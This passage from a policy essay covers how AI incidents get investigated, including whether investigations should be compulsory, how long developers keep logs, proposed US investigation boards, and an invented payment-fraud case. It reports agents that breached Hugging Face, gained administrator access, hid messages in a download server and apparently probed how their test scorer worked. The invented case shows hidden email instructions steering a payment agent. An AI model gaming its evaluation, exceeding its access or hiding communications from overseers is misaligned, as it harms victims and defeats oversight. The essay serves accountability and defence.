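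A victim's records show what an attacker did better than they show why. In July, after Hugging Face published a technical account of the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to their test. METR later read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Only the developer had the records needed to correct the earlier explanation.

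Victims' records can be incomplete or compromised as well. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions and that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Actions and events may have been counted differently, so the difference does not show how much is missing. The agents also gained administrator access to some of Hugging Face's systems, which could have let them alter evidence there.

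Some victims never notice an attack, so they delete their logs on the usual schedule. Notifying victims quickly also helps investigators, because the logs may still exist. In Anthropic's case, the earliest known break-in was in April, but the company notified the affected organisations in late July. By then, an organisation that keeps logs for 60 days would have deleted those from April.

### Proposals to make investigations compulsory

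GovAI recommends that laws require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It points out that the EU's reporting rules, under which OpenAI notified the authorities of the Hugging Face breach, don't require an outside investigation.

Requiring an independent investigation after an incident would be an improvement, provided the law defines "independent". Otherwise, a developer could choose a friendly investigator, limit the inquiry to events in a single week and still comply. A public authority should choose the investigator and approve the scope, and the developer should not be able to block an unfavourable finding.

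Investigating every incident would be too expensive. If each of the more than 80 cases in which OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents had needed as much AI analysis as the Hugging Face inquiry, the computing alone would have cost about $32 million at list prices. The authority could instead read short reports and select for investigation the cases that caused serious harm, revealed a new kind of failure or keep recurring. It should select them itself, because a developer has reason to describe its own incident as routine.

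Compulsory investigations might also make companies less candid, especially if victims can use the findings to sue them. American law bars the use of the NTSB's reports on probable cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though courts can still admit the facts its investigators gather. A similar rule for AI would let developers speak more freely without preventing victims from suing.

GovAI also wants laws to specify what data developers must keep. A proposal called SAFE, backed by more than 120 organisations, lists nine kinds, including prompts, agents' actions, permissions and human approvals, according to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*. TinyFish, which writes about AI agents, warns that an incident may become invisible if its evidence isn't on the list. The Hugging Face breach supports this warning, because the agents left their messages in a server for downloading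 software, which few people would have thought to list as a place where agents talk.

How long developers keep the data matters just as much. A 30-day limit would have erased Anthropic's evidence from April before the company searched for it in July. Keeping everything for years would be expensive and would expose users' private conversations. A law could set a long retention period, perhaps a year, for data from tests and training runs, which usually contains less personal information, and a shorter one for customers' conversations. Once someone suspected an incident, the developer would have to stop deleting anything related to it.

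The NTSB's experience also supports GovAI's call for authorities to check that developers make promised repairs. By the time the jet and the helicopter collided near Washington, the board had spent about 17 years recommending equipment to locate nearby aircraft. An investigator could publish a list of unfinished repairs, and a separate regulator could order the developer to complete them.

### An investigation board for AI

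CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposed a permanent independent agency in March 2024, before the recent break-ins. The agency would find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements. After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to run these investigations or at least review them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

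Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, as SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports. Like the NTSB, the board could issue subpoenas but would not regulate anyone. It would publish its findings and recommendations, study near misses and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

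Subpoena power would fix the main weakness of the Hugging Face inquiry, because OpenAI could no longer decide which records to supply. But the board's remit may be too narrow. The board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents in federal civilian systems and other systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. An attack on a company that hosts AI models might not be a priority, and an AI system that gave dangerous medical advice would probably fall outside the remit.

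A bipartisan bill would also create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 18 November 2026). Neither bill is known to have become law by early December 2026, and no permanent American body has the job of investigating AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates crashes.

The Biden administration launched the US Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from government and industry but no subpoena power. In 2024 the board published a harsh report on security failures at Microsoft, so a board that relies on voluntary cooperation can still criticise a powerful company. But in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. A board established by law, as Markey proposes, would be harder to abolish, although Brown's dismissal from the NTSB suggests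 that its members might still be dismissed.

### An invented incident, from complaint to repair

In this invented case, the invoice company's agent runs on an outside developer's model. Every midnight, the company sends a fingerprint of the day's log to an independent witness.

On 1 March 2027, a supplier complains that it has not received $48,000. The log shows that the agent paid the money into an unfamiliar bank account. The company's case officer pauses the agent and copies the log, the settings, the suppliers' emails and the staff's messages before anyone starts repairs. She also asks the developer to keep the version of the model that the agent used.

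On 2 March, the board's audit committee hires an investigator who has no ties to the developer or the team that runs the agent. He must find out which payments went astray, why, and why nobody noticed. He will start with February but may go back further.

By 4 March, the investigator has found 14 wrong payments in the log and 17 in the bank's records. The log's fingerprints match the witness's copies for every day except 18 February, the date of the three missing payments. An operations manager admits deleting those entries and says he mistook them for failed tests. The investigator can't tell whether his explanation is true, but can restore the missing entries from the bank's records.

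On 9 March, he finds that all 17 payments followed emails with hidden instructions to use a new account. The company had a rule that stopped payments to new accounts until an employee approved them, but the operations team had switched it off on 12 February because suppliers complained of delays. The developer gives him access to the same version of the model, and he repeats the 17 payments with fake money.

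| Hidden instructions | Approval rule | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Off | 17 |
| Removed | Off | 0 |
| Present | On | 1 |

The operations team wants the report to describe the incident as an outside attack. The investigator writes that the emails caused the agent to choose the wrong accounts, and that the team's decision let 16 of the 17 payments through. The rule would have missed the remaining payment because the fraudster's account was already on the approved list.

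The investigator publishes his report on 30 March. The developer has asked him to remove the wording of the hidden instructions, which other criminals could copy, and a sentence revealing that another customer had reported the same weakness in January. He removes the wording and tells readers he has done so, but he keeps the sentence about the other customer.

On 28 June, after the company and the developer announce their repairs, he repeats the 17 cases and adds 40 new ones. Two of these still produce wrong payments because the instructions are inside scanned images, so the audit committee keeps the case open. On 19 July he runs all 57 again and finds no wrong payments. The committee closes the case and sends the supplier the result.
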